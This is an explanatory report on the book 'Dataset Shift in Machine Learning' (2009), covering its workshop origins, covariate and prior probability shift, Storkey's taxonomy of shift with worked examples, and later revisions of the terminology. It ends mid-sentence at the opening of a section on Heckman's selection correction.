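# Dataset Shift in Machine Learning (MIT Press, 2009) as a teaching text

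## The book, its origin and the terms needed to read it

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data used to train a predictive model and the data the model is later used on. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, published by MIT Press in 2009, gives the example of an email spam filter on the first page of its preface. Developers collect messages, label each one as spam or legitimate, and train a program to reproduce the labels. This takes a few years, during which spammers change what they send. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues ask whether the filter will still be usable or will need adapting. The twenty-two researchers who contributed to the book disagree about which part of the problem is hard.

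### Inputs, outputs and risk

A predictive model takes an input $x$ (for the filter, the words of a message) and returns an output $y$ (spam or legitimate). Statisticians often call the inputs covariates. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the probability of every combination of input and output, and it determines several simpler distributions. The input distribution $p(x)$ gives the frequency of each kind of message, whatever its label. The output distribution $p(y)$ gives the share of all mail that is spam. The conditional distribution $p(y|x)$ gives the chance that a message with particular words is spam, and $p(x|y)$ gives the chance that a spam message, or a legitimate one, contains those words.

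The developers train the model on examples drawn from the training distribution, $p_{tr}(x,y)$, and then apply it to cases drawn from the test distribution, $p_{te}(x,y)$. "Test" here refers to deployment, so a developer who checks the filter on held-out training messages is not sampling from the test distribution.

A loss $l(x,y,\theta)$ measures how bad the model's prediction is on one case, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The risk is the expected loss over a whole distribution $P$:

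$$R[P,\theta,l] = E_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,l(x,y,\theta)\,].$$

Developers cannot compute the risk directly because they don't know the distribution. Instead, they compute the average loss on $n$ examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i l(x_i,y_i,\theta)$, and look for the $\theta$ that makes it small, usually with a penalty on overcomplicated fits. This average is a fair estimate of the risk under the distribution that produced the examples, but it estimates the risk in use only if the model will face the same distribution. Textbook methods assume that the training and test distributions are the same, $p_{tr}(x,y) = p_{te}(x,y)$.

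A model class is the set of relations that a model can express as $\theta$ varies. Straight lines are one such class. If the true relation between input and output is curved, no slope and intercept will reproduce it, and the class is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true relation. Much of the book's argument depends on whether one expects misspecification to be normal or avoidable.

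Two more terms recur throughout the book. A conditional model describes $p(y|x)$ but not $p(x)$, as in ordinary regression. Unlabelled test data are inputs from the test distribution whose outputs nobody knows yet, such as this week's mail before anyone has sorted it. They are usually easy to collect, and several of the book's methods need them.

### Covariate shift and prior probability shift

Dataset shift in the general sense is any case where $p_{tr}(x,y) \neq p_{te}(x,y)$. This definition is too broad to work with unless one also assumes that some part of the joint distribution stays the same. In chapter 8, Arthur Gretton and his co-authors give the starkest example, in which the two labels are swapped between training and test. A classifier that was nearly perfect becomes nearly always wrong, and the training sample contains no sign of the change.

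Probability theory offers two ways of cutting the joint distribution into parts:

$$p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x) = p(x|y)\,p(y).$$

Both equations always hold, so if the joint distribution stays the same, the choice between them is a matter of convenience. If it changes, it matters which factor changed. Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y|x)$ stays the same. Under prior probability shift, which later work calls label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x|y)$ stays the same.

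A toy spam filter with made-up numbers shows the difference. Suppose it looks only at whether a message contains the word "prize". In training, half the mail is spam, and the word occurs in 60% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, so it occurs in 35% of all messages. If the word occurs in only 20% of messages once the filter is in use, either kind of shift could be the cause.

| | Training | Test, covariate shift | Test, prior probability shift |
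|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with the word, $p(x)$ | 35% | 20% | 20% |
| Spam in all mail, $p(y)$ | 50% | 42% | 20% |
| Spam among messages with the word, $p(y\mid x)$ | 86% | 86% | 60% |
| Spam among messages without it, $p(y\mid x)$ | 31% | 31% | 10% |
| Spam that has the word, $p(x\mid y)$ | 60% | 41% | 60% |
| Legitimate mail that has the word, $p(x\mid y)$ | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The filter's learned probabilities are still right in the covariate shift column but wrong for every message in the last column, even though spam and legitimate mail there read exactly as they did before. The unlabelled messages look the same in both columns, so telling the two cases apart requires information beyond the inputs.

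Covariate shift is often described as the case where "only" the inputs change, which can be confusing because the overall share of spam in the table also falls, from 50% to 42%. "Only" means that, of the two factors $p(x)$ and $p(y|x)$, just $p(x)$ changes. A change in either factor generally changes the quantities on the other side of the equation as well.

A fixed $p(y|x)$ also does not guarantee that the training data help with the test cases. If every input carries a tag that records whether it belongs to the training or the test data, no tagged input can occur in both. A single $p(y|x)$ then fits the two data sets by construction, but the training data are no help with the test cases because the inputs do not overlap. Gretton and his co-authors therefore estimate test risk from training data only when the support of the test inputs lies inside that of the training inputs, where the support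 of a distribution is the region of input space to which it gives positive probability.

### The workshop at Whistler

The book's four editors, Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, Masashi Sugiyama, Anton Schwaighofer and Neil Lawrence, first took up a narrower form of the problem in a one-day workshop they organised after the 2006 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), a major machine learning conference. In the workshop's abstract, *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues observed that many proofs of statistical consistency (that an estimate approaches the right answer as data accumulate) assume training and test data have the same distribution. They wrote that in practice people very often face data in which $p(y|x)$ is the same but $p(x)$ differs. Their example was experimental design,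 where the experimenter chooses the training inputs and later inputs arise quite differently.

That is covariate shift, though the abstract does not use the term. The organisers' stated aim was to find out when it is worthwhile to address the difference in inputs explicitly, and what the sensible ways of doing so are. This was a cautious aim, because it allowed for the possibility that doing so often isn't worthwhile.

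One of the speakers, the philosopher David Corfield, wrote about the workshop before and after it. Corfield (2006), in *NIPS 2006*, suggested that in a way every prediction from experience has this problem, because if time is counted as an input, the training sample lies in the past while the predictions concern the future. He asked how people nonetheless seem to know that the date or the place matters for some questions and not for others. He also identified the technical issue. If the true distribution belongs to the family of models under consideration, the solution will converge to it as data increase, even when the inputs differ. He left open what to do when the models are known to be wrong and the inputs differ as well.

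The workshop met on Saturday 9 December 2006 in Whistler, Canada. NeurIPS's *2006 Workshops* (2006), the official schedule, lists it as one of twelve that day, with three hours of sessions from half past seven in the morning and three more in the late afternoon. People skied in the five-hour gap between them. According to Corfield's *Back from NIPS 2006* (2006), the organisers asked for talks that would start arguments and did not want a miniature conference.

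Corfield reasoned that a learning algorithm can be expected to reach its best performance with enough data from the right distribution, but that it needs background knowledge when the data are unrepresentative. People use such knowledge all the time. Someone who has never been to Africa or to a rainforest, for example, can infer a great deal about an unfamiliar animal's anatomy from seeing it suckle its young. Corfield asked the researchers present whether they were satisfied with their ways of giving such knowledge to a machine, and whether the frequentists had been more imaginative about it than the Bayesians. By frequentists he meant statistical learning theorists and users of support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier. His Bayesians were users of Gaussian processes, who express their prior knowledge as a probability distribution over functions. The frequentists present said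 yes to the second question, "naturally", as he put it. If they were right, he thought, the reason might be that background knowledge is hard to express as a probability distribution, or just that the Bayesians hadn't tried hard enough.

His account also shows when the book was written. He wrote that neural networks had seemed finished, displaced by support vector machines and Gaussian processes, although a new way to train deep networks had recently revived interest in them. The chapters accordingly use kernel methods (which include both of those), linear regression and logistic regression. A reader has to ask separately whether their conclusions apply to the very large, flexible networks that came later.

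### From workshop to book

Much of the book grew directly out of that Saturday's workshop. VideoLectures' *NIPS Workshops, Whistler 2006* (2006), an archive of recordings, includes talks by Amos Storkey, Matthias Hein, Lars Kai Hansen, Shai Ben-David and Sugiyama on the subjects of their later chapters, and Storkey's talk has almost the same title as his chapter. The title of another recording from the workshop, Smola's *Using features of probability distributions to achieve covariate shift* (2007), suggests a link to chapter 8. With Corfield's talk and the method against adversarial deletion of features that he heard described there, eight of the first ten chapters have a traceable counterpart at the workshop. The book did not include everything from the workshop. Peltonen and Kaski's workshop paper, *Learning when only some of the training data ...* (2006), dealt with the case where part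 of the training data comes from a different source than the test data, and neither of them wrote for the book.

The editors signed their preface on 15 July 2008, and the copyright date is 2009. MIT Press has since reissued the book in paperback. Booksellers list it as Quinonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2022), *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, with a release date of 7 June 2022 and 248 pages. The original's index begins on page 227, so the paperback has little room for new chapters and looks like a reprint rather than a revision.

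The subject widened between the workshop and the book's preface, though the contents changed less than the title. The workshop's title referred to inputs, while the book's title and opening definition concern the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. The preface introduces covariate shift as "a simpler case".

| Part | Chapter | Author | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction | 1 | Storkey | In what ways can training and test data differ, and when does the difference call for another model? |
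| | 2 | Corfield | What justifies carrying past experience over to a new time or place? |
| II. Theory | 3 | Hein | When does a biased sample leave the best possible classifier unchanged? |
| | 4 | Hansen | Can a Bayesian learner recover performance by tracking changes in the inputs? |
| | 5 | Ben-David | How large can the error on the test task be for a predictor learned on the training task? |
| III. Algorithms for covariate shift | 6 | Kanamori, Shimodaira | How heavily should training examples be weighted if the model is misspecified? |
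| | 7 | Sugiyama, Rubens, Müller | How should one choose a model, and the inputs to label, given the training inputs at hand? |
| | 8 | Gretton, Smola, Huang, Schmittfull, Borgwardt, Schölkopf | Is there a way to find the weights without estimating either input distribution? |
| | 9 | Bickel, Brückner, Scheffer | Can one optimisation yield both the weights and the classifier? |
| | 10 | Globerson, Teo, Smola, Roweis | Which classifier holds up best if an adversary deletes features? |
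| IV. Discussion | 11 | Shimodaira, Sugiyama, Storkey, Gretton, Ben-David | What does each author think matters? |

The introduction describes half a dozen kinds of shift, but the book's algorithms mostly address one of them, covariate shift. Part III, whose title restricts it to covariate shift, runs from page 85 to page 198, more than half of the main text. The discussion in part IV is six pages long.

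The preface names three recurrent themes, the first of which is capacity, or how rich a set of relations a model can express. The question is whether true conditional models, and sufficiently flexible ones, are entirely unaffected by a shift. Storkey argues in his chapter that a true conditional model is unaffected, because its prediction for a given $x$ does not depend on how common that $x$ is. Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira start from the opposite case, a model too simple for its target, where the usual estimate can be badly biased for the test population. The two positions are mathematically compatible, but they differ on which case a practitioner should expect.

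Another theme is projection, or whether one can transform the inputs so that training and test data look alike but still contain enough information to predict the output. The editors connect this with Corfield's philosophical question, because a transformation that works has in effect isolated something stable across the two settings. The remaining theme is reweighting, in which each training example counts in proportion to its importance weight, $w(x) = p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$, both in fitting a model and in cross-validation (judging models on held-back portions of the training data). How much reweighting can help depends on the answer about capacity, because the weights have little to correct if a flexible enough model is unaffected by covariate shift.

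The book belongs to MIT Press's Neural Information Processing series. In their foreword, the series editors, Michael Jordan and Thomas Dietterich, say that each of its workshop collections is to be "built around pedagogical introductory chapters". Part I serves that purpose here, mainly through Storkey's chapter. He describes it as an illustrative introduction and says he does not attempt a systematic review of the literature, which he considers far too large. He hopes to provide a structure that would let people relate the scattered work in the field. He opens with a camera company that wants to sell its pattern-recognition software for use on other cameras, a problem readers can understand without mathematics. The chapter soon becomes more demanding. Its illustrations use Gaussian processes, and he refers readers new to them to a separate textbook. The book's table of contents lists no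 exercises, so a lecturer teaching from it would have to write them.

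## Storkey's classification of differences between training and test data

Storkey thinks practitioners should work out how their data arose and what has since changed before they choose a method. He argues that a model can do well on every check against training data and still have the wrong structure for handling a change.

The toy spam filter that looks only for the word "prize" learns $p(y|x)$, but the causal order is the reverse, because a sender decides to advertise something and then picks the words. This doesn't matter as long as the share of spam stays the same, but once spammers send less mail, the learned probabilities are wrong. No check on held-out training messages can reveal the causal order.

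Storkey claims that, in general, a conditional model is safe if causation really runs from $x$ to $y$. Otherwise a change in some other variable, possibly one that nobody observes, will change $p(y|x)$. This matters because conditional models are a sensible default when the data distribution stays the same. He reports an informal consensus that they usually make fewer errors than generative models, which describe the whole joint distribution.

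Before the book, Storkey and Sugiyama published a shorter classification in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*. They distinguished three cases: a change in $p(x)$ with $p(y|x)$ fixed, a change in $p(y)$ with $p(x|y)$ fixed, and a change in the distribution of some hidden variable $r$ with $p(x,y|r)$ fixed. They called all three covariate shift. In the chapter, Storkey expands the list to six cases and keeps that name only for the first case above. Late in the chapter, however, he again writes "covariate shift" for a change in a hidden variable.

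In the table, an arrow $a \to b$ means that $a$ directly influences $b$.

| Category | Causal graph | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | $x \to y$ | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ |
| Prior probability shift | $y \to x$ | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ |
| Sample selection bias | $x \to y$, and both $x$ and $y$ point to a selection variable $v$ | Selection by $v$ applies to the training data only | The population, $p(x,y)$ |
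| Imbalanced data | As for selection bias, but only $y$ points to $v$ | The share of each class in the training data, by design | $p(x\mid y)$ |
| Domain shift | A hidden $x_0$ points to $y$ and to the recorded $x$ | The map $F$ in $x = F(x_0)$ | $p(y\mid x_0)$ |
| Source component shift | A source $s$ points to both $x$ and $y$ | The proportions or strengths of the sources | What each source contributes |

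### Changes in the inputs or the outputs

Storkey's example of simple covariate shift is predicting whether someone will have lung cancer in five years ($y$) from recent smoking habits ($x$). Future cancer cannot cause present habits, so the arrow runs from $x$ to $y$. Suppose a public smoking ban makes people smoke less. This changes $p(x)$ but not the risk for a person with given habits. Storkey therefore recommends no correction, and he regards weighting the training examples as a way to save computation.

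The example is simpler than real smoking data. In a footnote, Storkey sets aside confounding factors (causes of both smoking and cancer) and passive smoking. Passive smoking matters here because a ban also protects people who never smoked. If $x$ records only a person's own habits, the risk for "never smoked" falls after the ban, so $p(y|x)$ changes. For covariate shift to hold, $x$ would also have to include exposure to other people's smoke.

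Storkey's example of prior probability shift is a naive Bayes spam filter, which models how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then uses Bayes' rule to get the probability that a message is spam. If the share of spam changes and the new share is known, we can correct the filter by keeping $p(x|y)$ and replacing the old $p(y)$ with the new one.

The same correction works on the output of any classifier that gives sound probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is spam are

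$$\frac{p(\text{spam}|x)}{p(\text{legitimate}|x)} = \frac{p(x|\text{spam})}{p(x|\text{legitimate})} \times \frac{p(\text{spam})}{p(\text{legitimate})}.$$

Under prior probability shift the first ratio on the right stays the same, so the odds for each message change by the same factor as the odds for mail as a whole. Suppose that half the training mail was spam and the filter gives a message a probability of 0.8, which is odds of 4. If only 10% of mail is now spam, the overall odds have fallen from 1 to 1/9. The odds for the message fall from 4 to 4/9, and the probability is

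$$\frac{4/9}{1+4/9} = \frac{4}{13} \approx 0.31.$$

A filter that blocks every message with a spam probability above 50% would have blocked this message before the correction but would deliver it afterwards. The correction requires no retraining, but it depends on the wording of spam and of legitimate mail each following the same patterns as before. If the new share of spam is unknown, it has to be estimated from the test inputs. Storkey does this by averaging over the shares that fit those inputs.

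### Changes in which examples are collected

Under sample selection bias, some process admits certain examples to the training set and rejects others. Storkey represents it with a variable $v$ that equals 1 for admitted examples:

$$p_{tr}(x,y) = p(x,y|v=1) \propto p(v=1|x,y)\,p(y|x)\,p(x).$$

The chapter uses an equals sign where this report uses a proportionality sign. That omits the division by $p(v=1)$ needed to make the probabilities sum to one.

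Storkey gives several examples. A street survey misses people with poor mobility, who may be using other transport. Someone who measures speeds from a fixed point on a motorway will sample too many fast drivers, because more of them pass in an hour. Researchers who collect handwritten characters may throw out the illegible ones, and some characters are more likely than others to be illegible.

Storkey also puts regression to the mean under this heading. Suppose health officials find unusually high rates of an illness in some regions, introduce measures there, and see the rates fall. The rates might have fallen even without the measures, because the officials chose those regions for their high rates, and a rate that is unusually high partly by chance tends to be followed by one closer to the average.

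Storkey uses "sample selection bias" narrowly, to mean selection that depends on $y$. The remedy is to model the selection together with the outcome, as the economist James Heckman did in the 1970s. Selection that depends only on $x$ produces covariate shift, which leaves $p(y|x)$ unchanged.

Imbalanced data is a bias that developers introduce themselves. Loan defaults are rare, so a training set with enough defaulters to learn from might be too large to process. Developers therefore discard much of the data on people who repaid, which is plentiful and often easy to characterise. This leaves the training set with a much higher proportion of defaulters than the real population. To correct for this, developers weight each output probability by the reciprocal of the known bias, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the same calculation as in the earlier example of a spam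 filter trained on a balanced set and used on a mailbox that is 10% spam.

Storkey notes that people often skip this correction, sometimes because the classifier seems to work better without it. He attributes this only partly to carelessness, since one kind of error can matter more than the other. In emergency prediction, for example, people will accept several false alarms to catch one more real emergency. Skipping the correction, he points out, amounts to assuming that the balancing happens to match the relative importance of the two errors. In the spam example, an uncorrected probability of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 10%, so acting at an uncorrected 50% is the best policy only if missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It would be a coincidence if the true ratio were exactly nine, and a developer who knows the relative importance of the errors can set the threshold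 directly.

### Changes in measurement and in the mix of sources

Domain shift is a change in how people record or describe the world. Storkey's examples include inflation, which changes what a price means, and lighting, which changes how a colour looks. He supposes that there is some underlying quantity $x_0$, such as a price in yen adjusted to a fixed date, on which $y$ depends. Nobody observes $x_0$. They observe $x = F(x_0)$, and $F$ differs between training and test. The relation $p(y|x_0)$ is stable, but $p(y|x)$ changes with $F$. (The caption of his diagram has $p(y|x_0)$ in both places, which is evidently a misprint.)

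The remedy is to estimate the map and undo it. Cameras apply a curve called gamma correction to the brightness of each pixel, and the curve's shape depends mostly on one number. Given photographs of a similar scene from two cameras, one can adjust that number until the two distributions of pixel brightness match. If the second photograph instead showed a darker room, matching the distributions would wrongly brighten it, because part of the difference was in $x_0$.

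Storkey suspects that source component shift is the most common kind of dataset shift. The data come from several sources, each with its own characteristics, and the proportion from each source changes between the training and test data. For example, a retailer may buy the same product from several factories and change how much it buys from each. Similarly, the mix of traffic on a university's network depends on which students are around at that time of year.

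Suppose a retailer wants to predict whether a part will break ($y$) from its thickness ($x$), but has no record of which factory made it. At a given thickness, 2% of factory A's parts break and 10% of factory B's do. If each factory makes half of these parts, 6% break overall. If B later makes 90% of them, 9.2% break. So $p(y|x)$ has risen even though neither factory has changed anything.

That is mixture component shift, in which each example comes wholly from one unrecorded source. It resembles prior probability shift, except that the changed proportions belong to a hidden variable instead of the output. Storkey describes two other forms. In factor component shift, several influences act on every example at once:

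$$p(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k \Phi_k(x,y)\Big).$$

Each $\Phi_k$ is the form of an influence, $\alpha_k$ is its strength, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The forms stay the same between training and test data, but the strengths change. In mixing component shift, each measurement is an average over many cases. For example, a retailer might know only the breakage rate per shipment, when every box contains parts from both factories. The expected measurement at $x$ is the average of the sources' means, weighted by how much each source contributes at that $x$.

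### A Gaussian process method for a changed mix of sources

Storkey works out a full method for one of these cases, mixture component shift. It uses Gaussian processes, in which the data narrow a distribution over functions to those that fit. In his version, source 1 supplies all the test data and some of the training data, and source 2 supplies the rest of the training data. In the factory example, the retailer has stopped buying from factory 2 but still has its old records, which are not labeled by factory.

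Each source has its own Gaussian process for predicting $y$ from $x$, and its inputs form clusters, which Storkey describes with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. An exact solution would have to sum over every way of assigning the training examples to the sources. With 200 examples and two sources, there are $2^{200}$ ways. In simpler models, a small set of parameters lets the sum split into a separate sum for each example. A Gaussian process has no such set, so moving one example to another source changes the probabilities for all the rest. Storkey therefore uses a variational approximation. He treats the assignments and the two functions as independent and looks for the closest distribution of that form.

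1. Fit the clusters to the inputs by a standard method. This gives a first estimate of each source's responsibility for each training example, meaning the probability that the example came from that source.
2. Build a Gaussian process for each source from all the training examples, but divide the assumed noise variance $\sigma^2$ by the responsibility. An example with responsibility 0.9 for source 1 has variance $1.1\sigma^2$ in the model of source 1 and $10\sigma^2$ in the model of source 2, where it will have little influence.
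3. Compute what each of the two models predicts at every training input.
4. Update the settings of the Gaussian processes, the positions and widths of the clusters, and their proportions. The unlabelled test inputs enter here, because they help to locate the clusters of source 1 and show how common each one now is.
5. Recompute the responsibilities. A source's responsibility for an example rises if its clusters make the input likely and its function predicts the output well.
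6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then predict the test outputs with the model of source 1.

Storkey acknowledges the method's weaknesses. The procedure can settle on a local minimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves although a better one exists elsewhere. The user has to choose the number of clusters, and the criterion Storkey suggests for this is approximate and may fail. If nothing has shifted, the method may well do worse than an ordinary Gaussian process, because its extra freedom lets it attribute chance patterns to separate sources.

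He also observes that when the sources have well-separated inputs, they are easy to tell apart but the method is hardly needed, because each $x$ comes from only one source. The opposite case is more worrying, because if the two factories make parts with the same range of thickness, we cannot tell from the new parts' thickness which factory's breakage rate applies. The method is therefore most useful when the inputs overlap in some regions and differ in others.

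The chapter's section on the method has no experiments, but the earlier paper reports some on a closely related version. Storkey and Sugiyama generated 100 artificial problems, each with two linear relations, 200 training examples and 200 test examples. They compared four methods by mean squared error on the test data, choosing the number of clusters automatically.

| Method | Mean squared error | Problems on which the mixture method for shift did better |
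|---|---|---|
| Mixture method for shift | 0.61 | n/a |
| Importance-weighted least squares | 0.80 | 77 of 100 |
| Ordinary mixture of regressions | 0.88 | 84 of 100 |
| The one regression that best matches the test inputs | 2.86 | 72 of 100 |

Picking one regression was by far the worst method on average, yet it won 28 times. It probably did well when it picked the right regression and very badly otherwise. The comparison favours the new method, because the data came from the kind of process that method assumes. Storkey and Sugiyama say that this is no evidence about real problems. They also predicted the fuel consumption of cars, training on cars from one place of origin and testing on cars from two others. Here they used Gaussian processes, and all the methods that allowed for a shift beat the ordinary one, with theirs best overall. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single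 data set.

The paper also derives a connection between the mixture method and importance weighting. The derivation assumes that the training and test input distributions are known, that source 1 has one cluster, and that both sources have the same very large noise variance. With that much noise, an example's output gives no information about its source, so the responsibility depends only on the input and reduces to a constant times the importance weight. Weighted least squares is then the special case in which one learns nothing about the sources from the outputs. The paper's own method does use the outputs, which can give it an advantage.

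Storkey recommends testing any method in the setting where it will be used. Even a few labelled test examples are very informative about a shift, and in most settings he thinks it would be negligent not to collect any before release. He makes an exception for one-off predictions, such as an election forecast, because the labels arrive too late. He also recommends that the candidate models include one that assumes no shift.

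### Problems with the classification

The six categories overlap, as Storkey acknowledges. Imbalanced data is prior probability shift that the developers chose to introduce. He also shows that selection bias can be rewritten as source component shift by grouping all possible examples by their chance of being selected for the training data and treating each group as a source. If half the population has a 90% chance of being selected and the other half has 10%, the two sources make up 90% and 10% of the training data but 50% each of the test data.

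Storkey calls this rewriting unnatural and prefers to keep the two apart, because selection changes the measurement while source component shift changes the causes. They also differ in practice. Selection can only remove examples from the population, so anything in the training set could also appear in the test set. Under source component shift, the training set may contain examples that could not appear in the test set, as with the parts from factory 2.

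A more serious problem is that the categories are defined by different criteria. Covariate shift and prior probability shift are defined by which factor of the joint distribution changed. Selection bias is defined by how the sample was obtained, and imbalance by both how it was obtained and why the developers wanted it that way. A practitioner can therefore correctly place the same case in two categories.

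Storkey's classification also lacks a clear entry for direct changes in the relation between $x$ and $y$. In most of his graphs, $p(y|x)$ changes only as a by-product of something else, such as a new share of spam or a new camera. But people who used to want newsletters may start marking them as spam, so that the same messages arrive at the same rate with different labels. Gretton's example of swapped labels is an extreme case. Factor component shift comes closest to covering such changes. In logistic regression with one input, the slope is the strength $\alpha$ of the factor $\Phi(x,y) = xy$, so a change of strength is a change in how $y$ depends on $x$. Storkey doesn't point this out, and he offers no method for it. The omission is unfortunate in an introduction, because a reader who rules out every entry on the list might conclude that the old $p(y|x)$ still holds.

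### How later authors revised it

*Dataset Shift in Classification* (Moreno-Torres, 2013) reprints an article from the previous year in which Moreno-Torres and four colleagues tried to standardise the vocabulary. They had found at least half a dozen names for dataset shift, including "changing environments" and "fracture points", and incompatible definitions of covariate shift. In one definition, which their co-author Nitesh Chawla had helped to write, $p(y|x)$ changes, which is the opposite of the usual meaning.

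They divide problems by causal direction. In $X \to Y$ problems the inputs determine the class, and in $Y \to X$ problems the class determines the inputs, as a disease determines symptoms. They define covariate shift only for $X \to Y$ problems and prior probability shift only for $Y \to X$ problems. They add concept shift, which they note the 2009 book doesn't mention. Concept shift means that $p(y|x)$ changes but $p(x)$ does not in an $X \to Y$ problem, and that $p(x|y)$ changes but $p(y)$ does not in a $Y \to X$ problem.

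Selection bias becomes a cause of shift instead of a kind of shift. Selection that depends only on $x$ can produce covariate shift, selection that depends only on $y$ can produce prior probability shift, and selection that depends on both can produce any of the three. This removes much of the overlap in Storkey's list, since selection bias and covariate shift are no longer alternative labels for the same data and both can apply.

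The division by causal direction is harder to apply than it looks. Moreno-Torres and his colleagues give credit card fraud as a typical $X \to Y$ problem because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. But one could equally say that the strange purchases happen because a thief has the card, which makes it a $Y \to X$ problem. The kind of shift one is allowed to diagnose depends on which direction one chooses.

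The article's formal definition of prior probability shift is correct, but its concluding summary mistakenly says that $p(y)$ changes while $p(y|x)$ stays the same. That description usually fits ordinary covariate shift, as it did for the toy filter. A student who followed the summary would leave the filter's 0.8 uncorrected when it should become 0.31.

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) gave a reason for the assumption in Storkey's graphs that one factor stays fixed while the other changes. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so there is no reason to expect the mechanism to change when causes become more or less common. Such a change leads to covariate shift when we predict an effect from its cause, and to prior probability shift when we predict a cause from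 its effect. Recognising a handwritten 7 is an example of the second case, because the writer's intention produces the image.

They credit Storkey with both of these cases and then add others that need stronger assumptions. One is a change in the relation itself, which they call concept drift. Suppose that $y = \varphi(x) + N$, where $N$ is noise that doesn't depend on $x$. If only the function $\varphi$ has changed, one can learn the new function from new labelled pairs and keep what one learned about the noise from the old data. This fills the gap in Storkey's list, but it requires labelled test data and a restrictive form for the noise. The paper has no theorems or new experiments, so it supports the independence assumption mainly with plausible examples and a reanalysis of other people's results on a related question.

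Real inputs often include both causes and effects of the output. A doctor predicting lung cancer may know that a patient smokes, which is a cause, and has lost weight, which is an effect. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) covers this case. If the causes are $x_C$, the output is $y$, the effects are $x_E$, and the setting $D$ influences only the causes, then the joint distribution is the product of $p(x_C|D)$, $p(y|x_C)$ and $p(x_E|y)$. Only the first factor depends on $D$. The probability of $y$ given both kinds of input comes from the other two factors, so it is the same in every setting, and covariate shift holds. The rule that covariate shift occurs only in $X \to Y$ problems is therefore too strict, unless one counts this as an $X \to Y$ problem even though some of its inputs are effects.

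Recent papers mostly keep the first two of Storkey's categories and vary the rest. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses only covariate shift and concept shift. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) treats covariate shift and prior probability shift as the major types and allows both at once, through a sampling weight with one part that depends on the covariates and another that depends on the outcome. Setting the outcome part constant leaves pure covariate shift, and setting the covariate part constant leaves pure prior probability shift.

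*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) adds a new category, conditional probability shift, in which $p(y|z)$ changes for some features $z$ while the distribution of the other features given $y$ and $z$ stays the same. If $z$ is age, for instance, a disease might become more common among the old but not the young, while its symptoms in each age group stay the same. Prior probability shift cannot describe this change because it has a single $p(y)$ for everyone.

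Knowing the types of shift isn't enough to tell which one applies. In *Search for dark matter subhalos among unassociated Fermi-LAT sources* (2025), the training data are gamma-ray sources that astronomers have matched to known objects, and the target data are sources without a match. In principle, either covariate shift or prior probability shift could explain the difference between the two groups.

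The recent work closest in spirit to Storkey's is *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, by Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026). They list four standard types of shift: covariate shift, concept shift, label shift, and a change in $p(x|y)$ with $p(y)$ fixed, but object that this scheme is "agnostic to causal structure". In their imaginary example, a hospital's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fails at a second hospital. The inputs have a different distribution there, so the investigators try importance weighting, which barely helps. The second hospital turns out to use different monitoring equipment, and the model needed calibration instead. Storkey would have called this domain shift and also recommended calibration.

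Other ideas from his chapter reappear under new names. Butler and colleagues use "confounder shift" for a change in a hidden common cause of $x$ and $y$, which alters $p(x)$, $p(y)$ and $p(y|x)$ together even though every mechanism stays the same. The example of parts from two factories has this structure. Butler and colleagues also have a category that Storkey lacked, definition-level shifts, for changes in what the data mean. When doctors replaced one set of criteria for sepsis with another, the group of patients labelled as having it changed, regardless of any change in the patients themselves.

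The two later schemes differ on how often several things change at once. Moreno-Torres and his colleagues thought that cases where both factors change were rarer than the rest and impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues hold that such joint shifts are "more common than not in healthcare". Neither group gives a count, but hospitals do differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping at the same time, which makes the later view more plausible for medicine. That would be a problem for any method that requires the user to name a single type of shift. A causal graph helps because the user can mark several changes on it. But the graph has to be right, and Butler and colleagues concede that for real systems it is often wrong or incomplete.

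## Sample selection bias when the outcome affects who is sampled

A bank that wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan knows what happened to the loans it approved, but not whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Matthias Hein uses this example at the start of chapter 3 and points out that in such cases even the most careful choice of training set would not prevent sample selection bias.

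Let $s=1$ if the bank approves an application and $s=0$ if it doesn't (Storkey calls this variable $v$). The training distribution is then

$$p_{tr}(x,y)=p(x,y|s=1)=\frac{p(s=1|x,y)\,p(x,y)}{p(s=1)}.$$

Storkey's printed equation 1.13 leaves out the divisor, which is the share of all applicants that the bank approves. The divisor is the same for every applicant, but when selection depends on $y$, models that predict different repayment rates also imply different approval rates. Leaving it out can therefore change which model fits the approved loans best. Some of Hein's results also require its actual value.

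Approval and repayment can be statistically dependent given $x$, the application form, even though neither causes the other and repayment comes after the decision. Suppose the loan officer also interviews each applicant but doesn't write down her impressions. If her impressions are any good, then among people with identical forms, the ones she approves will be more likely to repay.

This kind of selection can hide a strong relationship. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992), a review for sociologists, describes studies of students at American colleges that found that scores on the SAT admissions test did little to predict who would graduate. But those students had already decided to apply, gained admission and chosen to attend, partly for reasons the researchers couldn't see. When Charles Manski and David Wise modelled these stages together with graduation, they found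 that SAT scores strongly predicted who would graduate.

### Heckman's correction

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the problem as one of a missing variable in a regression. He applied his method to women's labour supply, where the difficulty is that only women with jobs have wages to observe. For the bank, let $y$ be the profit on a loan. The method uses two linear equations:

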